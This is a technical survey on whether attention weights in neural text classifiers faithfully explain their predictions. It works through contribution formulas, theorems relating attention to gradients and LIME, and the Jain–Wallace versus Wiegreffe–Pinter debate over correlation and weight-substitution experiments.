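The structured embedding has $r$ rows, and Lin and colleagues' readout is not linear. It passes the embedding through a layer of units that replace negative numbers with zero. The contribution formula then holds to first order. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to row $i$, meaning how fast the logit changes with each number in that row, and let $a_t^i$ be the weight that hop $i$ gives position $t$. The contribution of position $t$ is

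$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_t^i\,(g_i \cdot h_t)$$

For this kind of readout, the contributions add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant. They predict the effect of removing a position less reliably, because removal may switch some units on or off and so change the gradients. The gradients also differ from text to text, so a hop that matters for one review may be irrelevant to the next.

The summed attention map shades position $t$ by its total weight $A_t = \sum_i a_t^i$. We can write the contribution as $c_t = A_t \bar z_t$, where $\bar z_t$ is the average of $g_i \cdot h_t$ over the hops, weighted by how much each hop attends to the position. The map ranks position $t$ above position $u$ correctly, by size of contribution, only if

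$$A_t\,|\bar z_t| > A_u\,|\bar z_u|$$

To contribute more than another word, a word with twice the total weight needs an average readout score more than half as large, ignoring signs. The attention map would be a reliable guide to contributions if heavily weighted positions also tended to have large readout scores, but neither the softmax nor the penalty on overlapping hops enforces this.

The two hops used earlier, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), give a summed map of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Suppose the readout depends only on the first number in the second row of $M$, so that $g_1 = (0, 0)$ and $g_2 = (1, 0)$. With the hidden states (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), the contributions are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6. The first and third words look equally important on the map, but the third contributes sixteen times as much as the first. The second word looks least important but contributes three times as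 much as the first.

A word's contributions through different hops can also cancel. If $g_1$ were (−1, 0), the contributions would be −0.7, 0 and 1.4, because the second word adds 0.3 through one hop and subtracts 0.3 through the other. The summed weights do not show this, and neither do 30 separate maps unless the reader also knows the gradient for each row.

### From hidden states to input words

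So far the contributions belong to hidden states. A word acts on the logit by more routes, because in a BiLSTM changing the word vector $x_t$ changes the hidden states at the other positions too. Each of those hidden states in turn affects the logit twice, as part of the sum and through the attention score that sets its own weight. For one hop and a linear readout, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s a_s\, J_{st}^\top \Big[\, w + (z_s - y)\,\nabla e_s \Big]$$

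$J_{st}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state $h_s$ with respect to the word vector $x_t$, and $\nabla e_s$ is the gradient of the attention score at position $s$ with respect to $h_s$. In the brackets, $w$ covers the first route, a change in what the model adds up, and the other term covers the change in weights. Raising a position's attention score raises the logit only if the position's readout score is above the current logit, the same comparison as in the erasure formula. Jain and Wallace's gradient scores hold the weights fixed, so they include only the $w$ term.

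The word's own weight $a_t$ appears only in the term where $s = t$, and the other terms use the weights of other positions. The structured embedding adds a sum over hops, with $g_i$ replacing $w$ and each hop's own score and average replacing $z_s$ and $y$.

For example, suppose a classifier gives the words in "not good" attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The readout score at "not" is 0, and the score at "good" is −2 because the hidden state there also encodes the negation. The logit is −1.8, and the contribution formula assigns all of it to the position of "good". If we delete "not", rerun the whole model and get a readout score of 2 at "good", the logit becomes 2 and the label flips. Treating the position's contribution as the word's contribution would therefore wrongly attribute the negative label to "good".

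### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a classifier with one multi-head attention layer and no recurrent encoder. Leaving out the recurrent encoder let them derive formulas for two other explanation methods and compare them with attention term by term. Each head, like a hop, has its own attention distribution. It turns the word vector $e_t$, which includes the word's position, into a value $v_t = W_v e_t$ and a key $W_k e_t$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ depends on how well the key matches a query $q$, which comes from a special classification token. The head sums the values, weighted by $\alpha_t$, and multiplies the result by a learned row vector $W_\ell$, so the readout score of a position within a head is $W_\ell v_t$. The output $f$ averages the heads, and a positive $f$ means a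 positive review.

Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to a word vector. With a single head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{W_\ell v_t - f}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

where $d_{\text{att}}$ is the length of the keys. With several heads, the gradient is the average of such expressions. This is the chain-rule formula without the routes through other positions, since here a word affects only its own value and key.

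The attention weight multiplies everything in the brackets, and the first term in the brackets is the same for every word in the text. When the second term is small, the size of the gradient is therefore proportional to the attention weight. Lopardo and colleagues see this as part of the reason attention weights and gradients correlate. It also makes the correlation weaker evidence that attention weights explain predictions, because the correlation would hold even at positions whose readout score is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector includes the readout score again, since the first term then becomes $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, the position's signed contribution.

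The second theorem concerns LIME, a method that explains a prediction by watching how it responds to missing words. LIME makes many copies of the text and in each one replaces a random selection of the words with a placeholder. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original. The coefficient of a word in the linear model is its LIME score. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

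$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell \left( \alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t \right)$$

Here $v'_t$ is the value of the placeholder at the same position, and $\alpha'_t$ is the weight it would get in a text made up only of placeholders. LIME therefore measures 3/2 times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. The factor of 3/2 comes from how LIME samples its copies and does not affect the ranking.

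The result assumes that there are many copies and that distant copies count almost as much as close ones. It also assumes that every word in the text is different, that the values are bounded, and that the exponentials of the attention scores stay between two positive constants. The text must be short compared with the model's input window, whose unused positions contain blanks that also receive attention.

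The last two conditions together restrict the theorem to cases where, as the window grows, each word's weight shrinks towards zero and nearly all the attention goes to the blanks. Replacing a few words then barely changes the total that the softmax divides by, so the dilution that made position 1 matter in the three-position example disappears from the formula. We can infer little from the theorem about sharply focused attention, such as the weights of around 0.98 that Du and colleagues found in their relation extractor.

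The formula fitted actual LIME scores well on a negative film review of 99 tokens, even though only 71 of its words were distinct. On another review, the average and the maximum of the attention weights over the heads both ranked "popular" first, unlike LIME and all the gradient methods. All the methods rated "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the word vector marked it as negative.

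Lopardo and colleagues discuss the case $W_\ell v_t = 0$, in which the readout discards whatever an attended position supplies. They write that $\alpha_t$ then has no influence, whatever its value, and they count it as an advantage of LIME that it reflects this. That is correct for the contribution $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, but the gradient and LIME formulas each have another term. The gradient keeps the part containing $-f$, because more weight on position $t$ means less on the others. The LIME score keeps the placeholder's part and is zero only if the placeholder's readout score is also zero. The criticism of attention maps still holds, because a map shades the position by $\alpha_t$ regardless of $W_\ell$.

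They conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful insights than the weights alone. The theorems support this in that both methods take the readout into account. But the theorems don't establish that either method is faithful. A LIME score measures the effect of replacing words, so it can change with the choice of placeholder.

Much of this applies to the hidden states in the models of Lin and colleagues. The derivative with respect to a hidden state has the same two terms, with $h_t$ in place of $v_t$ and the readout's gradient in place of $W_\ell$, and the attention weight again multiplies both. Combining heads poses the same problem as combining hops.

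The results about words do not carry over to a BiLSTM, where the gradient for a word also includes paths through other hidden states and so is no longer proportional to the weight at the word's position. The LIME theorem fails too, because its proof assumes that replacing one word leaves the values at all other positions unchanged, and in a recurrent encoder those values would change. Lopardo and colleagues had no formula for deeper models. In a classifier with six attention layers, they compared LIME scores with the average attention in the first layer on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores.

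### When training puts weight on informative words

Attention maps often shade sensible words, even if nothing forces weights and contributions to agree. This is partly because training can increase a word's weight and the size of its readout score together, and a map ranks positions correctly when the two rise together. Three analyses show this happening in classifiers that attend directly to word vectors, with no encoder to mix in context.

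Sun and Lu analysed gradient descent in a model of this kind, assuming that each word occurs only in positive texts, only in negative texts or evenly in both. Training tends to raise the attention scores of words tied to a label and leave those of neutral words unchanged. The result depends on a scaling factor that divides the scores before the softmax. On short film-review extracts, a factor of 10 gave positive and negative words higher scores than neutral ones, as predicted. With a factor of 100, positive words had lower scores than neutral words, yet accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. The weights had become nearly equal, so the model was close to averaging, and its predictions depended mainly on the readout scores.

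The range of the scores also limits how strongly a map can distinguish words. The scoring formula in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* ends in a tanh that keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no word can receive more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, however informative it is. Weights are relative, so a word can get the largest weight in a text even if its score is low. Sun and Lu found that all the words in the three-word text "is this progress" had negative attention scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative.

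Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for a stricter setting in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. In this setting, every text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and all its other words are evenly split between the labels. A single training step moves each word vector along the readout direction in proportion to how unevenly the word is split. If the query's direction then converges as training continues, the word that occurs with only one label gets the highest attention score in each text, though the evenly split words may tie with it unless a further condition holds.

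The proof requires word vectors with more than $10^{44}$ numbers each, even for a dataset of just two texts with two words each, so its practical support comes from experiments. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on IMDB and Yelp reviews and found that words more strongly tied to either label got higher attention scores. They had already removed punctuation and common function words, which eliminated many of the uninformative words that might have attracted weight. The pattern also describes which words tend to get high scores across the whole dataset, and the prediction for a single review can still depend on something else.

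*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a case where few tokens are informative and their signal is weak. Every token is a vector of random noise. In positive examples, a few tokens at random positions also contain a fixed signal vector $\xi$ multiplied by a strength $\theta$. A classifier that averages the tokens dilutes the signal, so as the number of tokens $L$ grows, it becomes perfectly accurate only if $\theta$ grows faster than $\sqrt{L}$. Attention with the best possible parameters needs $\theta$ to be only slightly more than $\sqrt{2 \ln L}$. For 179 tokens, these expressions are about 13.4 and 3.2. Replacing the softmax with a function that treats each position separately removes attention's advantage, so the advantage depends on the softmax lowering the weights of other positions when it raises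 the weight of one.

Training can find such parameters quickly. Barnfield and colleagues start with all parameters at zero, so attention is initially plain averaging. The first gradient step turns the readout partly towards $\xi$, which lets the second step turn the query. With enough training examples per dimension, the query ends up almost exactly parallel to $\xi$, but it may point in the opposite direction, depending on the loss, the share of positive examples, the signal and the learning rates. If it does, informative tokens get less weight than noise. Too little data or badly chosen learning rates can leave the query poorly aligned, and the attention classifier can then be less accurate than plain averaging.

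With a well-aligned query, the informative tokens in a positive example have higher attention weights and higher readout scores, so an attention map would correctly highlight them. Negative examples contain no signal, but their weights must still sum to 1. The map therefore highlights the noise that most resembles the signal, even though the correct label depends on the signal's absence.

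## Do attention weights agree with gradient and leave-one-out scores?

The algebra shows that attention weights and contributions can differ, but not by how much they differ in trained models. Jain and Wallace studied this by comparing attention weights with gradient scores and leave-one-out scores. They reasoned that weights that faithfully explain predictions should rank the words of a text in roughly the same order as these other measures of importance.

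### The comparison

Seven of their tasks were to sort single texts into two classes. The texts were sentences from film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that might mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), business or world news (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for diabetes and one for anaemia. The other tasks used questions about CNN news articles, three sets of artificial questions called bAbI, and the sentence pairs of SNLI. Each of these tasks had a second input, which supplied the query for the attention layer.

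Jain and Wallace's main models had a BiLSTM and one set of additive attention weights, so they avoid the complications of several hops. For contrast, they also trained models with what they called an averaging encoder, which passes each word vector separately through the same small layer. The hidden state at "good" then contains nothing from "not". These models still learn attention weights, so the average is weighted.

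For every test text, they computed the Kendall correlation of the attention weights with the gradient scores and with the leave-one-out scores over all the words, then averaged the correlations within each class.

Their gradient score is the derivative of the output with respect to the vocabulary entry that is 1 for the word at that position. By the chain rule, this equals the word vector multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it, so the score is a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing the word vector with zeros. They ignored the score's sign.

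The gradient scores were computed with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly but the model paid it the same attention as the map shows. The drawback is that if "not" affects the output mainly by drawing attention towards "good", its gradient score may be close to zero, although its leave-one-out score would include this effect.

With the averaging encoder, as in the model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, some correlation between gradient scores and attention weights follows from how the gradient is calculated. If the weights are held fixed, a word's gradient score is its attention weight times the size of its readout score, apart from a factor shared by all the words and any constant term in the encoder's layer.

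### What the correlations were

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.40 means that two measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order, and a correlation of 0.08 means they do so for 54%. Chance alone would give 50%. The table gives the mean correlations with attention weights, with a range where the mean differs between classes or bAbI tasks.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
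|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
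| bAbI, three tasks | 8, 67 and 421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the BiLSTM, no average correlation reaches 0.5. The gradient correlations are higher with the averaging encoder on every dataset, and Jain and Wallace found a similar gap for leave-one-out scores, averaging about 0.375. They suspected that the BiLSTM was the cause, because each of its hidden states can carry information from the whole text.

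Correlations for individual short texts often differ widely from the average. The standard deviation on SST is about 0.2, so it would be normal for one sentence to have a correlation of 0.2 and the next 0.6.

Jain and Wallace also reported how often the correlation for a single text was statistically significant. It was significant for every discharge summary, to two decimals, but for only 58% to 59% of SST sentences, although the average correlations were about the same. The difference comes mostly from length. If two orderings of $n$ words are unrelated, their Kendall correlation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

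$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

At the usual 5% level, a sentence of 19 words needs a correlation of about 0.33 to be significant, while a summary of 2,188 tokens needs only about 0.03. A correlation of 0.03 means the two measures agree on 51.5% of pairs. A significant correlation on a long text is therefore evidence that the measures are related, but it doesn't show that the attention map is a usable guide to the other measure.

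Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. In the BiLSTM models, their correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between leave-one-out scores and attention, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between gradient scores and attention. SNLI was the only exception. We should expect the two to agree fairly well, because gradient scores estimate the effect of replacing a word vector with zeros and leave-one-out scores measure the effect of deleting the word. Their closer agreement therefore doesn't necessarily make attention the outlier.

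### The follow-up on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the gradient comparison on two collections of hospital records. The models predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, 25 kinds of acute condition, and complications after hip or knee surgery. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. Correlations between attention and gradient scores were 0.24 to 0.49 with a BiLSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 with the averaging encoder. All were statistically significant, as expected with notes this long.

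On the diabetes summaries, one of the clinical tasks, learned attention weights raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.706 to 0.775, yet the correlations were still below 0.5. This helps to answer the objection that the original results may not apply to tasks where the weights matter. The correlations were very low on 20 Newsgroups, but the weights may matter little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that a BiLSTM with equal weights had an F1 score of 0.934 on that task, compared with 0.942 for one with learned weights.

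Jain and colleagues also computed attention weights from a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word the same score in every context. These weights could differ considerably from the learned ones, but substituting them in the trained BiLSTM reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the tasks. For readmission, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.71 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

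### Noise from unimportant words

Kendall correlation counts all pairs of words equally, and in a long text most pairs contain two words that hardly matter. An IMDB review of average length has 179 words and so 15,931 pairs, of which only 11% include any of the ten most heavily weighted words. If attention and gradient scores agreed perfectly on those pairs and only by chance on the rest, the correlation would be 0.11. The reported 0.37 must therefore come mostly from the order of the other words, and agreement about the ten most heavily weighted words could be much better or worse than 0.37.

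Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two imaginary methods both give "great" the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall correlation, which compares only ranks, is therefore −0.43, although the two sets of scores look similar. Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and is 0.99 here.

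The diabetes results may show the same problem in real data. Jain and Wallace thought that attention agreed better with the other measures where a few words nearly determine the positive label, as in the diabetes summaries and the drug-reaction tweets. The tweets fit this, with an average leave-one-out correlation of 0.40 in the positive class and 0.29 in the negative class. For diabetes, the average is lower in the positive class, at 0.38 compared with 0.44. But a few decisive words barely affect a Kendall correlation over 1,858 tokens, so the diabetes averages are a poor test of the idea.

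Jain and Wallace acknowledged the noise but doubted that it explains their results. The noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores and the correlations for the averaging encoder. Both were higher than the BiLSTM's correlations with attention.

These replies are weaker than they look, because both comparisons involve measures that are related by construction. Gradient and leave-one-out scores estimate similar effects, so they can agree even about words that hardly matter. In the averaging encoder, the gradient score contains the attention weight as a factor. The leave-one-out score does too, because deleting a word there has the same effect as erasing it at the attention layer, and the formula for that effect includes the weight. Words with low attention weights therefore tend to rank in the same order under both measures. Nothing guarantees this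 in a BiLSTM, so noise could lower its correlations more.

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) includes a replication with the same limitation. On IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and SST, the attention weights of a BiLSTM had Kendall correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 with the gradient scores of words, but 0.77 to 0.80 with those of hidden states. The correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.17 to 0.35 for words and 0.49 to 0.79 for hidden states. The word and hidden-state comparisons used the same texts and correlation measure, so long texts don't make a high Kendall correlation impossible. But the gradient for a hidden state contains the attention weight as a factor.

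Pearson correlation is a better check because it depends mainly on the large scores. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five newer methods and got similar results with Kendall and Pearson correlations. This suggests that noise among unimportant words doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Agreement could still be good for the top few words, a possibility that Jain and Wallace left open. They pointed out that testing it would mean choosing how many words to count and then comparing two lists that may contain different words.

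### Is agreement a fair test?

Neely and colleagues used their results to argue against the test itself. They applied five methods to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. The methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text), DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input), and two approximations of SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

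*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that the five methods had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention for the BiLSTM. For DistilBERT, the means were 0.11 and 0.17. If low agreement ruled out attention as an explanation for DistilBERT, it would rule out nearly every other method too. At most one of them could be close to the truth, and the correlations would not show which.

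They also objected that maps that look alike can have unrelated rankings. In one example, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between them was 0.01. They added that there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which of them should come first. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, states the underlying assumption that a high correlation with another method is only worth aiming for if that method is nearly ideal.

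The first objection is weaker for BiLSTMs that classify a single text, the models at the centre of this dispute, because the other methods did agree with one another on those models. On IMDB, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations of 0.59 to 0.73 with one another and 0.20 to 0.25 with attention. On SST, the correlations were 0.47 to 0.87 with one another and 0.11 to 0.14 with attention. But on SNLI, the three methods agreed with one another (0.17 to 0.27) no better than with attention (0.22 to 0.32), which matches the exception Jain and Wallace found.

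Even the agreement on single texts may be fragile. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on IMDB, Neely and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.73, but Jukić and colleagues report 0.28 for a BiLSTM of the same design with different word vectors. Attention also doesn't always disagree most with the other methods. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed best of all the methods compared, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on one dataset.

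Leave-one-out scores also depend on how the word is removed. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, ranked three explanation methods by how much a sentiment classifier's output changed when they altered the text according to each method's scores. Leave-one-out ranked first when they deleted the important words. A method that averages over likely substitutes ranked first when they replaced those words with substitutes, and a method that masks words with blanks ranked first when they blanked out the unimportant ones. Since each method ranked first on the test that most resembled it, Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar an explanation method is to the test, rather than its faithfulness.

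Gradient scores have not consistently done better than attention on a different kind of test either. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the 10% of words that a measure ranked highest, retrained the model and recomputed the ranking, then repeated the process with another 10% each time. If the measure is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when they mask random words. They summarised the difference as a percentage, where 0 means the measure did no better than random.

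| Dataset | Attention | Plain gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 |

The last column is the closest to Jain and Wallace's gradient score, though it keeps the sign and doesn't hold the attention weights fixed. Attention does worse than gradient times input on SST, about equally well on IMDB, and better on SNLI and diabetes, so when the two disagree, the gradient score is not necessarily right. One limitation of the test is that it retrains the model many times, so it evaluates a type of model rather than one trained model. Another is that the choice of words to mask can reveal the correct label, which makes a measure look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues also found that the largest drops in performance usually came within the first 10% or 20%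 of words masked, and inferred that the rankings become noisy further down, which is another reason to distrust correlations over whole texts.

Neely and colleagues suggest trying several explanation methods and having people check whether the results match their intuition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this would test plausibility, not faithfulness. The 2021 version of the paper instead recommended diagnostic tests, and accepted rank correlation only where the correct ranking is known.

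A BiLSTM's attention weights correlate only weakly with leave-one-out scores, so its attention map is a poor substitute for deleting each word and rerunning the model. This holds even if neither method is the ground truth. The correlations don't establish whether the weights are unfaithful in every useful sense, because deletion measures only one way a word can matter, and the weights might still identify the hidden states that drive the prediction. Jain and Wallace wrote that how strong the correlation should be is subjective, but they thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures should give practitioners pause. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed much of the rest of Jain and Wallace's paper but found this part convincing, and aimed their criticism at the experiments with altered attention weights.

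## What happens when the weights of a trained model are changed

Changing the attention weights of a trained model and checking whether its output changes is a more direct test than comparing the weights with other measures of importance, since nobody knows which measure is right. Researchers have shuffled the weights, searched for very different weights that leave the output unchanged, and set chosen weights to zero. In all these experiments they run the encoder once, keep its hidden states fixed and rerun only the readout, so any change in the output must come from the new weights, and the results concern hidden states rather than words.

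### Shuffling the weights

If the words with the highest attention weights are the reason for a prediction, moving those weights to arbitrary words should change the prediction. To test this, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each test text 100 times, measured the total variation distance (TVD) between each new output and the original, and recorded the median.

A text with three positions is short enough to try every order of the attention weights. Suppose the readout scores are 0, 2 and −1, as in the earlier example, and the model's attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logit is then 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for the positive class.

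| Weights | Logit | Probability of "positive" | TVD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (original) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The median is about 0.125, so the order of the weights matters a lot here. It often mattered much less in trained models. Jain and Wallace plotted each text's median change against its largest attention weight and found many texts with a large weight but a small change. For example, their model gave one film review an output of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative. Judging by the attention map, the word "waste" was largely responsible, but the median change from shuffling the weights was only 0.006.

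For a two-class model with a linear readout, we can work out what shuffling does to the logit. Over all possible shuffles of a text of $T$ words, each position gets an average weight of $1/T$. The shuffled logits $y'$ therefore average $\bar z$, the plain average of the readout scores, and their variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(y') = \frac{1}{T-1}\,\sum_t \left(a_t - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)^2 \sum_t \left(z_t - \bar z\right)^2$$

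Shuffling the attention weights can't change the logit if all the weights are equal or all the readout scores are equal. If a text has one large weight and most shuffles still barely move the logit, the readout scores must be similar at most positions, including the one with the large weight. That could be because the text repeats its evidence or because the encoder has spread the evidence across positions. Shuffling can't distinguish these explanations.

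The output can also change very little because the prediction is very confident. A given change in the logit moves a probability less near 0 than near 0.5. Raising an output from 0.01 to 0.016 takes a logit increase of about half a unit, from −4.6 to −4.1, and the same increase would raise an output of 0.5 by 0.12. This is part of the reason the median change for the film review is only 0.006.

Shuffling had large effects on the diabetes task when the patient did have diabetes. Jain and Wallace thought this was again because a few words nearly determine the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted another exception in the same results: shuffling also made a considerable difference on questions about CNN news articles. They called this the most open-ended of the tasks. The model has to pick one name from an article, so most other positions can't replace the one with the answer.

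### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle may miss alternatives that would leave the output even closer to the original. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for them directly, one text at a time. Writing $\hat\alpha$ for the model's own weights and $\hat y(\alpha)$ for the output with weights $\alpha$, they looked for $k$ alternative sets of weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

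$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum increases with the alternatives' distance from the model's weights, and the other increases with their distance from each other, so that the search doesn't find the same alternative $k$ times. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification. It was 0.05 for question answering because small changes spread over many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD.

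In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty of 500 times the average amount by which the alternatives exceeded it. The paper prints this penalty with a plus sign, which would reward exceeding the limit and is presumably a mistake. They then discarded any alternative that was still over the limit and recorded the largest JSD among the rest.

For many texts, this JSD was close to the maximum of 0.69. In these texts, almost all the weight could move to positions that had hardly any before, and the output would stay within the tolerance. In the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output was still 0.01. For a clinical note from the follow-up by Jain and colleagues, the output went from 0.694 to 0.699.

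Alternative attention weights are easier to find when the model's prediction is confident. For an output of 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts every logit below about −3.9, but for an output near 0.5, it accepts only logits within 0.04 of the original. This could explain the film review result, but not the clinical one, where the original output of 0.694 is not close to 0 or 1 and the change to 0.699 shifts the logit by only 0.02.

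A JSD close to 0.69 means less if the original weights were spread over many words. Suppose a model gives equal weight to all 179 words of a review. Moving all the weight to one word gives a JSD of 0.68, even though the original weights did not single out any word as important. To check for this, Jain and Wallace plotted the largest JSD against the largest original weight. Very different alternatives were somewhat harder to find when the original weights were concentrated, but the trend was weak. Every dataset had texts with a high attention weight and a very different alternative.

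Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative prediction. They treated the weights as belonging to words, but the weights apply to hidden states. If nearly all the weight is on one position, the logit nearly equals the readout score there, so when such alternative weights give the same prediction, that one hidden state is enough to produce it. "Was" doesn't describe a film's quality, so the hidden state there has probably picked up information from the rest of the review. The alternative weights are a poor guide to which words mattered, but they show that the readout could have reached the same output without relying on the hidden state at "waste".

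Some of the alternative attention weights for question answering are less strange than they look, because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter observed, they select another occurrence of the correct word, which would give the right answer anyway. For example, one bAbI example consists of the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Selecting "garden" in either sentence would give the right answer.

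Diabetes was again an exception, with low JSDs for patients who had the disease and high JSDs for those who did not. This fits the algebra of the equal-output set, in which the weights are nearly fixed if only a few positions have the high readout scores needed to produce the logit. No particular passage in a summary shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so many different weightings produce the prediction "no".

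Jain and colleagues repeated both the shuffling and the search on their five clinical tasks, and predictions stayed the same in a clear majority of cases. Adding attention to an LSTM had raised the area under the ROC curve on these tasks by around 10 points, for example from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year, so the predictions weren't stable just because attention was useless. But an attention layer can be useful without depending on its exact weights, and replacing them with weights from a logistic regression had reduced these models' accuracy only slightly.

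Later summaries sometimes overstate the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that very different weights "could produce identical predictions". But the original search allowed a small change in the output, and for patients with diabetes it mostly failed to find very different weights. The review also concludes, more carefully, that a model's use of one attention pattern doesn't prove that the pattern was necessary.

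### Weights that no model produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative weights do not come from a model. A trained network computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the encoder and the readout. The search instead sets the weights directly, separately for each text, and does not show that any setting of the parameters would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people took attention for an explanation because the model had learned which words to attend to, whereas the search sets the weights without that learning.

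Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that the attention layer itself might be unlikely to produce their alternatives. The discussion continued on blogs, and the two sides later summarised it together in a talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). Jain's side agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single map, but asked why, if so, papers print maps for a handful of examples.

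That is a fair question for anyone who prints such maps, but it doesn't justify the strongest reading of the search results. We can study how the readout responds to weights regardless of where they came from, just as a pharmacologist can learn what a hormone does by injecting a dose the body would never release. But Jain and Wallace also suggested that the alternatives are "equally plausible" as explanations. Showing that a fixed readout gives nearly the same output with them isn't enough to establish this, because the model computed one set of weights and not the others. Showing that a model could just as well have attended elsewhere requires training one that does, which Wiegreffe and Pinter later tried.

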